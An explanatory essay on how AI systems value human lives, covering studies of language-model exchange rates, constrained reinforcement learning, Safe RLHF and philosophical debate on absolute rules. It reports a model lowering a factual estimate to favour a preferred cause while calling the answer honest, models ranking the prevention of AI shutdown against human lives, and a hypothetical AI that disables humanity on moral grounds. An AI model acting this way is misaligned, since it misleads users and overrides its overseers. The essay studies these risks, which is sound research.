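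Five models made more than 1.2 million choices. In about half, they compared countries on matters such as culture, democracy and life expectancy. In the rest, they compared 50 outcomes, including preventing one death in each of seven world regions, receiving various sums of money, saving animals and stopping an AI's shutdown.

The overall order of the 50 outcomes barely changed between settings, but 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The rank correlation between settings averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. A high correlation was likely because the list ran from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which any sensible ranking would put far apart.

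To calculate exchange rates, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another. They then compared the largest and smallest values of each ratio across the five settings. At the median, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. When they measured lives against 1 million or 100 million dollars, the median was 1.89 times, so the amount of money equivalent to a life nearly doubled between settings.

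| Model | Median shift in exchange rates | Outcomes that changed rank | Lowest rank correlation between two settings, lives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69-fold | 44% | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.15-fold | 60% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.33-fold | 70% | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49-fold | 60% | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68-fold | 70% | 0.96 |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest shifts in exchange rates, yet it ranked the outcomes involving human life in almost the same order in every setting. The shifts were mainly in how those outcomes compared with everything else. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video blog and for none in the other three settings.

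The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five settings, while a typical pair of settings differed by a factor of 1.55. Dividing by a utility close to zero also exaggerates small changes. If an outcome's utility falls from 0.2 to 0.1, every ratio with that utility as the denominator doubles, though the model's choices may hardly change. This could account for some of the largest shifts, which exceeded 20-fold for a tenth of pairs. Mazeika and colleagues calculated their rates differently, from a logarithmic curve, so the ten-to-one figure can't be multiplied by 2.47.

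The result is still hard to dismiss as noise. In country comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B, Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the task made a significant difference in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent for paraphrasing the question and 5 per cent for changing the randomness of the model's output. This helps to reconcile the study with Mazeika and colleagues' evidence of stability, which came mostly from changes of wording and format. They also added long software logs, but the model did not have to make its choice as part of the software task.

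In the neutral setting, which used bare questions, all five models ranked the richer countries of the Global North higher than they did on average across the settings. A designer therefore cannot assume that an exchange rate measured with bare questions will hold when the model drafts a news report or advises a hospital.

Trhlik and colleagues leave open why the settings matter. The model's valuations might change, or the model might be predicting what a teacher or a Reddit user expects to read. Either would have the same effect on someone relying on the model's decisions.

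### Training in a chosen set of values

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to improve a model's valuations by training it to match a simulated citizen assembly. In a real assembly, randomly selected people discuss a question and then vote. For each question, the team used a language model to simulate a short discussion and vote among ten people with profiles based on US census data. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to choose each option as often as the simulated citizens had.

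In the revised version of *Utility Engineering*, training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions held back from the training data. The model's political bias also visibly decreased. This is good evidence that training can change a model's stated valuations, even on questions it wasn't trained on.

It is less clear how far this extends. The first version of the paper describes 15,932 questions about 373 outcomes, with a fifth of the questions held back for testing. Each outcome therefore appeared in about 85 questions, and if the team divided the questions at random, about 68 of those were used in training. Most of the test would then have consisted of new pairings of familiar outcomes. The test questions also had the same format as the training questions. As with the cart that stopped for anything blue, a model that had adopted the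 assembly's values would have looked the same in training as one that had learned how to answer this type of question.

Another measurement shows the same gap. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and checked how often the model named the option with the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60 per cent of the time, and the small model 36.6 per cent of the time before retraining and 30.0 per cent afterwards. A corrected set of utilities would therefore leave most of the small model's free answers unexplained. The retraining results also don't include exchange rates between lives, so they don't show whether the model came to value lives equally across nationalities.

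### From stated choices to actions

No lives are at stake when a model answers "A" to a hypothetical question. Critics of *Utility Engineering* pointed out that people, too, answer a questionnaire about a burning museum differently from how they behave in a fire. Mazeika replied that what a language model writes is effectively what it does, and that we would worry about a person who said they hated another country even if they had never harmed anyone from it.

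Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's rating of an outcome affects its behaviour. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each task was part of a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Some of these outcomes saved the lives of people of a given nationality or religion. For each model, they compared entries written for an outcome it had rated highly with entries written for one it had rated poorly. A panel of other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

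| Difference between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| Highly rated outcome or poorly rated outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well or not | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, so offering to save 1,000 lives produced no detectable improvement over offering nothing. The other three results show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference.

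This counts against the idea that models work harder for outcomes they rate highly, at least in writing tasks. It tells us less about a model that rations hospital beds, because such a model only has to choose between patients and needs no incentive to favour one over another. In the comments on *Do LLMs Have Desires*, a reader noted that it is hard to make lives seem at stake in an essay competition while keeping the task realistic. The author agreed and suggested that other researchers try different tasks.

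The link between models' stated preferences and their behaviour looks stronger for advice, which is closer to a choice between people. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' stated preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

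*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's values can also influence answers that should have nothing to do with them. In one test, a user asked for the number of spots on all the world's giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was 40 million or less, and to a bad cause if it was higher. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly describing its answer as honest. In another test, several models asked to pick a leisure activity at random for a user tended to pick the ones they had said they preferred.

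In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues tested models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. The models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This differs from Zhou and Ackerman's result, perhaps because helping the recipient was part of the task and not a reward for doing it well. Betley and colleagues caution that many of the biases they found were small and that they did not test high-stakes, real-world tasks.

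Stated preferences can also make a model look more generous than it is. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when answering standard preference tests than when making choices in strategic games. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) avoids relying on stated preferences by making 20 models carry out the tasks they choose, but the models choose between kinds of work, not between human lives.

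A more direct approach is to infer a model's exchange rate from decisions like the ones it would make in use. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its decisions and the probabilities behind them, then calculate which weights on the possible errors best explain the decisions. If a model prescribes antibiotics whenever it puts the chance of a serious infection above 10 per cent, it is treating a missed infection as nine times as bad as an unnecessary prescription. Because the calculation uses the model's own probabilities, it separates how the model weighs the outcomes from how accurate its probabilities are. Researchers could repeat the test with patients of different nationalities. If the threshold fell to 5 per cent for one group, the model would be treating a missed infection in that group as 19 times as bad as an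 unnecessary prescription.

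## Caps and absolute rules in place of a price

A harm weight sets how much benefit must come with each unit of harm, but it doesn't set the total harm. The system allows any harm that brings enough benefit, so the total can change even when the weight doesn't. A designer can instead cap the total and let the required benefit per unit vary. A stricter alternative is an absolute rule, which no benefit can outweigh.

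### The same system with a price and with a cap

With a cap, the system maximises its task reward while keeping expected harm at or below a limit, d:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{task reward}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{harm}]\le d$$

Suppose one controller sets the speed of all a hospital's medicine carts. Driving faster brings more deliveries but also more injuries, and at a speed that causes an average of h injuries a year, the deliveries earn 200√h points. If each injury subtracts 100 points, the controller maximises 200√h − 100h. Delivery points rise at a rate of 100/√h per additional injury, which equals the penalty when h = 1. The controller therefore accepts an average of one injury a year, and a cap of 1 in place of the penalty would have the same result.

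The results differ once the benefit changes.

| Benefit from accepting h injuries | Injuries at a price of 100 | Injuries with a cap of 1 | Price implied by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67√h (a third as much) | 0.11 | 1 | 33 |
| 200√h | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 600√h (three times as much) | 9 | 1 | 300 |

When the benefit triples, a controller with a fixed penalty per injury lets injuries rise to nine a year, while the cap holds them at one. At that level, allowing slightly more harm would gain 300 points per additional injury, so the capped controller behaves as if the penalty for an injury were 300 points.

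Whether the cap is an improvement depends on whether the extra benefit is real. If it is, and 100 is the right price, nine injuries give a net value of 900 and one injury gives only 500. If the formula exaggerates the benefit, which is still 200√h, nine injuries give −300 and one gives 100. The fixed price is therefore 400 points better than the cap in the first case and 400 worse in the second. A cap protects people when a capable optimiser finds a way to inflate its reward, provided that the formula records the harm. A cap on bumper contacts, for example, would not limit the number of patients who break a hip jumping out of the way.

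When the benefit falls to a third of its earlier value, the price cuts injuries to about one every nine years. Under the cap, the controller has no reason to stay below the limit, so it keeps injuring one person a year for very little benefit. A designer can avoid this by combining a price of 100 per injury with a cap of one injury a year.

### Finding the price that meets the cap

Training methods commonly enforce a cap by searching for the harm weight that achieves it. In the Lagrangian method, the system maximises

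$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{task reward}]-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{harm}]-d\right)$$

At any given λ, this ranks policies exactly as a fixed weight on harm would, because λd is the same for all of them. But training also changes λ, raising it while expected harm is above d and lowering it while harm is below d. In the example with the tripled benefit, a weight of 100 leads to nine injuries, so λ rises. At 200 there are 2.25 injuries, and at 300 there is one. If λ overshoots to 400, injuries fall to 0.56 and λ comes down again.

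*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a method for training models that handle both images and text, updates the weight with the rule

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where J_C is the average amount by which recent harm exceeds the cap and α sets the size of each step. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives the weight a maximum. Once λ reaches that maximum, the cap becomes an ordinary price again. If λ could not go above 200 in the example, injuries would settle at 2.25 a year despite the cap of 1.

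### When a cap prevents a rescue

Suppose a fire breaks out in the hospital. Rushing breathing equipment through the crowded corridors would injure two people on average and save 50 others from injury. If the cap allows the carts to cause at most one injury, the carts have to leave the equipment where it is. With a price of 100 points on every injury, whatever its cause, the trip would subtract 200 points and prevent a loss of 5,000.

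The designer could make the cap cover every injury in the building. But at least two people are hurt either way, so no option would satisfy the cap. A Lagrangian method would keep raising λ, and eventually the least harmful option, here sending the carts, would score best. This works only if λ can still change during the fire.

A cap on expected harm shares a weakness with a price because both treat Goodall's reactor, which has a small chance of killing thousands, the same as one certain death.

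### Caps tested on new patients

λ usually adjusts only during training. If the system's parameters are then fixed, it keeps the policy it has learned even when new conditions push harm above the cap. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect with eight methods of constrained reinforcement learning. Their systems recommended insulin and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Each system trained on one patient and then advised nine others of the same type, who differed in traits such as sensitivity to insulin.

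The limits included keeping glucose in the healthy range more than 80 per cent of the time and a clinical risk index below 5. Seven of the eight methods met both limits on the training patients, and none met either limit on the new patients. The table shows four of the seven.

| Method | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
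|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |

PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag enforce the cap by adjusting the weight on harm. CPO and CUP enforce it in other ways, but their results worsened by similar amounts. Training on a single patient is a severe test, and more varied training would probably narrow the gap.

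Kwon and colleagues then added a safety check during use. A separate model forecasts the patient's glucose after each likely action, and the check lowers the probability of choosing an action if its forecast is below 80 or too high. This leaves a margin of 10 above the lower danger limit of 70. If forecasts are more than 10 too high at most 5 per cent of the time, an action that passes has at least a 95 per cent chance of keeping glucose above 70. For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, the check raised PPO-Lag's time in range by 14 percentage points, to 93 per cent. But the check depends on the forecasts, and an unannounced meal can make them inaccurate.

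A simpler check with fixed rules often made matters worse. It responded to high glucose with a large dose of insulin, which could push glucose too low. The system then recommended food, and glucose swung back up. The fixed rules did better than the forecasts only when the underlying policy was very poor.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that a policy breaks its safety limit after conditions change. If the probability was α in the original conditions, then after a change of size δ it is at most α + Lδ, where L measures how sensitive safety is to the change. With α at 1 per cent, L at 2 percentage points per unit and a change of three units, the bound is 7 per cent. The result assumes that the effects of actions change smoothly with conditions. It is of little use for a cart that suddenly gains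 the ability to open fire doors, because L could then be very large.

Constraints can still help after conditions change. In a simulated navigation task from *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025), a new danger zone appeared after training. Average violations rose from 1.10 to 1.86 with a hand-coded constraint, from 0.83 to 1.52 with a learned one, and from 1.76 to 2.59 with none, though results varied widely over the ten trials.

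### Capping harmful answers from language models

Researchers have applied the same method to chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank answers once for helpfulness and once for harm. The crowdworkers also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers used these judgements to train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, where a harm score above zero meant the answer was unsafe.

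The researchers wanted every answer to score zero or less for harm. Because that is hard to enforce, they capped the average score instead and added an adjustable safety margin. The size of the margin greatly affects how many harmful answers the cap allows. If harmless answers score −5 and harmful ones +5, an average limit of 0 allows half of all answers to be harmful, while a limit of −4 allows one in ten.

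Three rounds of training cut the share of harmful answers from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent on the team's test questions, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. These gains cannot be credited entirely to the cap, because from the second round the team also trained on new questions that had exposed weaknesses in earlier versions.

Dai and colleagues compared the adjusting weight with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less put too much emphasis on helpfulness, and weights of 5 or more put too much on harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still gave smaller improvements than the adjusting weight. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the one the adjusting method settles on should produce about the same trade-off. The advantage may therefore come from changing the weight during training, or the best fixed weight may lie between the values tested.

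A cap also depends on the model that scores harm. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that the scoring model from Safe RLHF reacted to alarming words. It rated an answer unsafe for telling a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. They also blame training on rankings, because five answers produce ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels, so training the model to rank one safe answer below another can make it score the lower one as unsafe. They trained their own scoring model on safety labels alone.

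They also replaced the adjusting weight with a fixed penalty that applies only to harm above the cap:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]-\lambda\,\max\{0,\ \mathbb{E}[\text{harm}]-d\}$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 10, breaking the cap can gain at most 10 points. With a penalty weight of 1,000, exceeding the cap by more than 0.01 loses more than 10 points, so the best policy exceeds it by at most 0.01. This guarantee holds only if the possible benefit is limited. In the hospital example, a penalty of 400 on injuries above the cap would hold them at one a year if the benefit tripled, but injuries would reach 2.25 a year if the benefit rose sixfold.

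In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight rather than calculating one from the theorem. Human judges preferred their model's answers in about 60 per cent of comparisons, including on prompts designed to get round its safeguards. The method still caps only average harm, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is safe.

Other researchers have tried to strengthen the cap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires statistical confidence that the model meets its limit. That confidence applies only to questions like those used in the check. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of the average. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances helpfulness against harm as the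 model writes.

### Giving life absolute priority

Any finite weight on human life can be outweighed, and a cap permits harm up to its limit. A designer who finds both unacceptable might make the weight infinite, but the objective can then fail to rank the options, because infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity. The corridor and the back route both carry some risk of death, so both score minus infinity. Staying in the bay scores the same if a patient might die waiting for medicine.

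The designer could instead have the cart compare risks of death first and consider everything else only to break ties, which philosophers call lexical priority. The cart would then give up any number of deliveries to reduce the risk of death by one in a trillion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes this approach as "implausibly fanatical".

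Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that absolute moral rules cannot deal satisfactorily with risk. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, develops the argument by asking how certain a court must be of someone's guilt if punishing the innocent is always wrong. If any chance of innocence rules out punishment, the court can never convict. If only certain innocence rules it out, the rule almost never applies. The court could set a threshold, such as a 1 per cent chance of innocence, but if 1,000 convicted people each have a chance just below that, about ten will be innocent.

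A threshold can also forbid a combination of actions that it permits separately. In Jackson and Smith's example, two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people unless you shoot the skier causing it. The rule allows you to shoot a murderer but absolutely forbids shooting an innocent skier who has no idea of the danger. Suppose you may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 10 per cent, and each skier has an independent 8 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one, but you may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 15.4 per cent. Applying the threshold to each shot separately would let you kill both skiers with two bullets, but would still forbid killing them with a single bullet that hits both.

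The same problem affects a machine that repeatedly takes small risks. If a cart has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing someone on each trip, it has a 63 per cent chance of killing at least one person in 1,000 trips. Whether it breaks a 1 per cent threshold depends on whether the designer measures risk per trip or per year.

### Attempts to rescue absolute rules

Some philosophers apply the threshold to each person separately. Both shots are then allowed, because neither skier faces too high a risk of wrongful death. Huemer objects that this rule permits exposing a crowd to risks just below the threshold but forbids exposing one person to a risk just above it. With a threshold of 0.1 per cent, it could permit a 0.09 per cent risk to each of 10,000 people, which would kill nine on average, and forbid a 0.11 per cent risk to one person.

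In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney answers the charge that any threshold is arbitrary. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you would rather go to a game. Keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad. If you made no promise, painting is worth 5 and the game 20. If there is a 50 per cent chance that you promised, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some.

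| Chance of an outcome worth at least | 5 | 20 | Keeping a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Going to the game | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Painting is therefore the better choice. Below 50 per cent, the game is more likely to give you at least 20, and this argument no longer settles the choice. The threshold follows from the structure of the values, so nobody has to pick it. But it is far too high for most decisions about safety, since a 49 per cent chance of killing someone would fall below it.

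Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that a rule which judges each action only by its own risks cannot meet four conditions at once: always give an answer, allow some risks, forbid others that fall short of certainty, and treat morally equivalent actions alike. He argues that a rule can meet all four if it compares each action with the available alternatives, for example by forbidding any action that carries more risk of wrongdoing than necessary.

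Designers can also imitate an absolute rule with finite numbers by capping the benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000 points, while saving lives can never add more than 100 in total. An action certain to kill an innocent person is then never worthwhile, however many people it would save, but an action with up to a 10 per cent risk of doing so can be. The 10 per cent is the threshold B/λ, with B at its maximum of 100 and λ at 1,000.

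Limiting the benefits can make a system refuse to save many more people because of a small risk of killing one. Suppose saving n people earns 100n/(n + 10) points and killing one person loses 1,000. Saving 90 people then earns 90 points and saving 990 earns 99. A system that could save 990 people instead of 90, at an added 1 per cent risk of killing one, would refuse because the gain is 9 points and the expected penalty is 10.

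### Rules that could make an AI system dangerous

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, considers whether designers could make any AI system safe by adding absolute prohibitions to its other principles. He raises the problems of paralysis and arbitrary thresholds, and adds that a threshold alone gives no reason to prefer the less harmful of two forbidden actions. A system forced to cause either 1,000 deaths or human extinction must choose the 1,000 deaths, so the designer also needs a way to compare forbidden outcomes.

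He also argues that a system could follow a respectable moral theory and still threaten humanity. Many philosophers reject absolute rules but hold that causing harm is much worse than failing to provide an equal benefit. Suppose harm counts ten times as much as benefit. A life with five units of pleasure for every unit of pain then scores 5 − 10 = −5, although the person living it may be glad to exist. A system that followed this principle would conclude that having children is wrong.

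That conclusion alone would not lead the system to attack anyone. Moral rules of this kind usually govern a person's own actions, so the system might just refuse to help people have children. But D'Alessandro points out that some philosophers think we should break a rule once to avoid breaking it many more times later. A system that expected people to use it to settle other galaxies could foresee itself helping to create 10²³ or more new beings. On this view, it might disable today's roughly 10¹⁰ people to prevent that.

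The scenario requires a very powerful system, an unusual moral conclusion and a disputed view about preventing one's own future wrongs. D'Alessandro thinks some moral rules could produce safe behaviour. He also notes that people tend to doubt a theory that leads to a monstrous conclusion, but that designers cannot rely on an AI system to do the same.

Reasonable rules can also conflict. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, imagines a general who orders an AI-controlled army to secure the US Capitol. A government legal office has approved the order, but the AI judges the office's reasoning to be unsound. The AI may assist a coup if it obeys, but if it refuses, it puts its own reading of the law above that of an official authority. Ranking the rules would settle some conflicts, but the system would still have to decide how likely a coup must be before the higher rule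 applies.

### The price implied by consistent choices

Defenders of numbers reply that a system with no written value for a life still has an implicit one. If a cart accepts a 1-in-10,000 risk of killing someone to gain 2 points but refuses a 1-in-1,000 risk for the same gain, it acts as if a death subtracted between 2,000 and 20,000 points. More such choices would narrow the range.

When caps imply different prices in different places, some people are harmed for no extra benefit. Suppose two hospitals each have a cap of one injury a year, and accepting h injuries earns 200√h points at the first and 600√h at the second. If both reach their caps, they earn 800 points in total and injure two people. A single price of 250 points per injury would lead to 0.16 injuries at the first hospital and 1.44 at the second. They would still earn 800 points, but with 1.6 injuries in total. People at the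 second hospital could fairly object that they face more danger, even though the total has fallen.

A more general argument comes from expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out conditions that consistent choices might satisfy. One is that an option that is best whether or not it rains should also be best when you don't know if it will rain. Another, called continuity, is that a forbidden option should stay forbidden if the probabilities change very slightly. If someone's choices meet these and a few more technical conditions, a theorem shows that they match the choices of a person who assigns a number to each outcome and maximises the probability-weighted average. The theorem applies even if the chooser has never thought of life as having a numerical value.

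Defenders of absolute rules can reject the conditions. Infinite values typically violate continuity, and a cap can violate the condition about rain. Suppose a cart has a cap of 1 on expected harm. A steady plan causes 1 unit of harm and earns 10 points in either weather. A variable plan causes 2 units of harm and earns 30 points in rain, but causes no harm and earns nothing in dry weather. If rain is certain, the cart chooses the steady plan because the cap rules out the variable one. If dry weather is certain, it chooses the steady plan because that earns more. But if rain and dry weather are equally likely, the cart chooses the variable plan, which averages 1 unit of harm and 15 points.

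This counts against caps if we think learning the weather should not overturn a choice in this way. Some moral views raise a deeper objection because they treat the risk itself as a wrong. If a driver speeds past a school and hits nobody, an objective that scores only what happened gives the trip the same value as a safe one. Someone who thinks the driver wronged the children by endangering them will reject that score, whatever price the designer sets on an injury.
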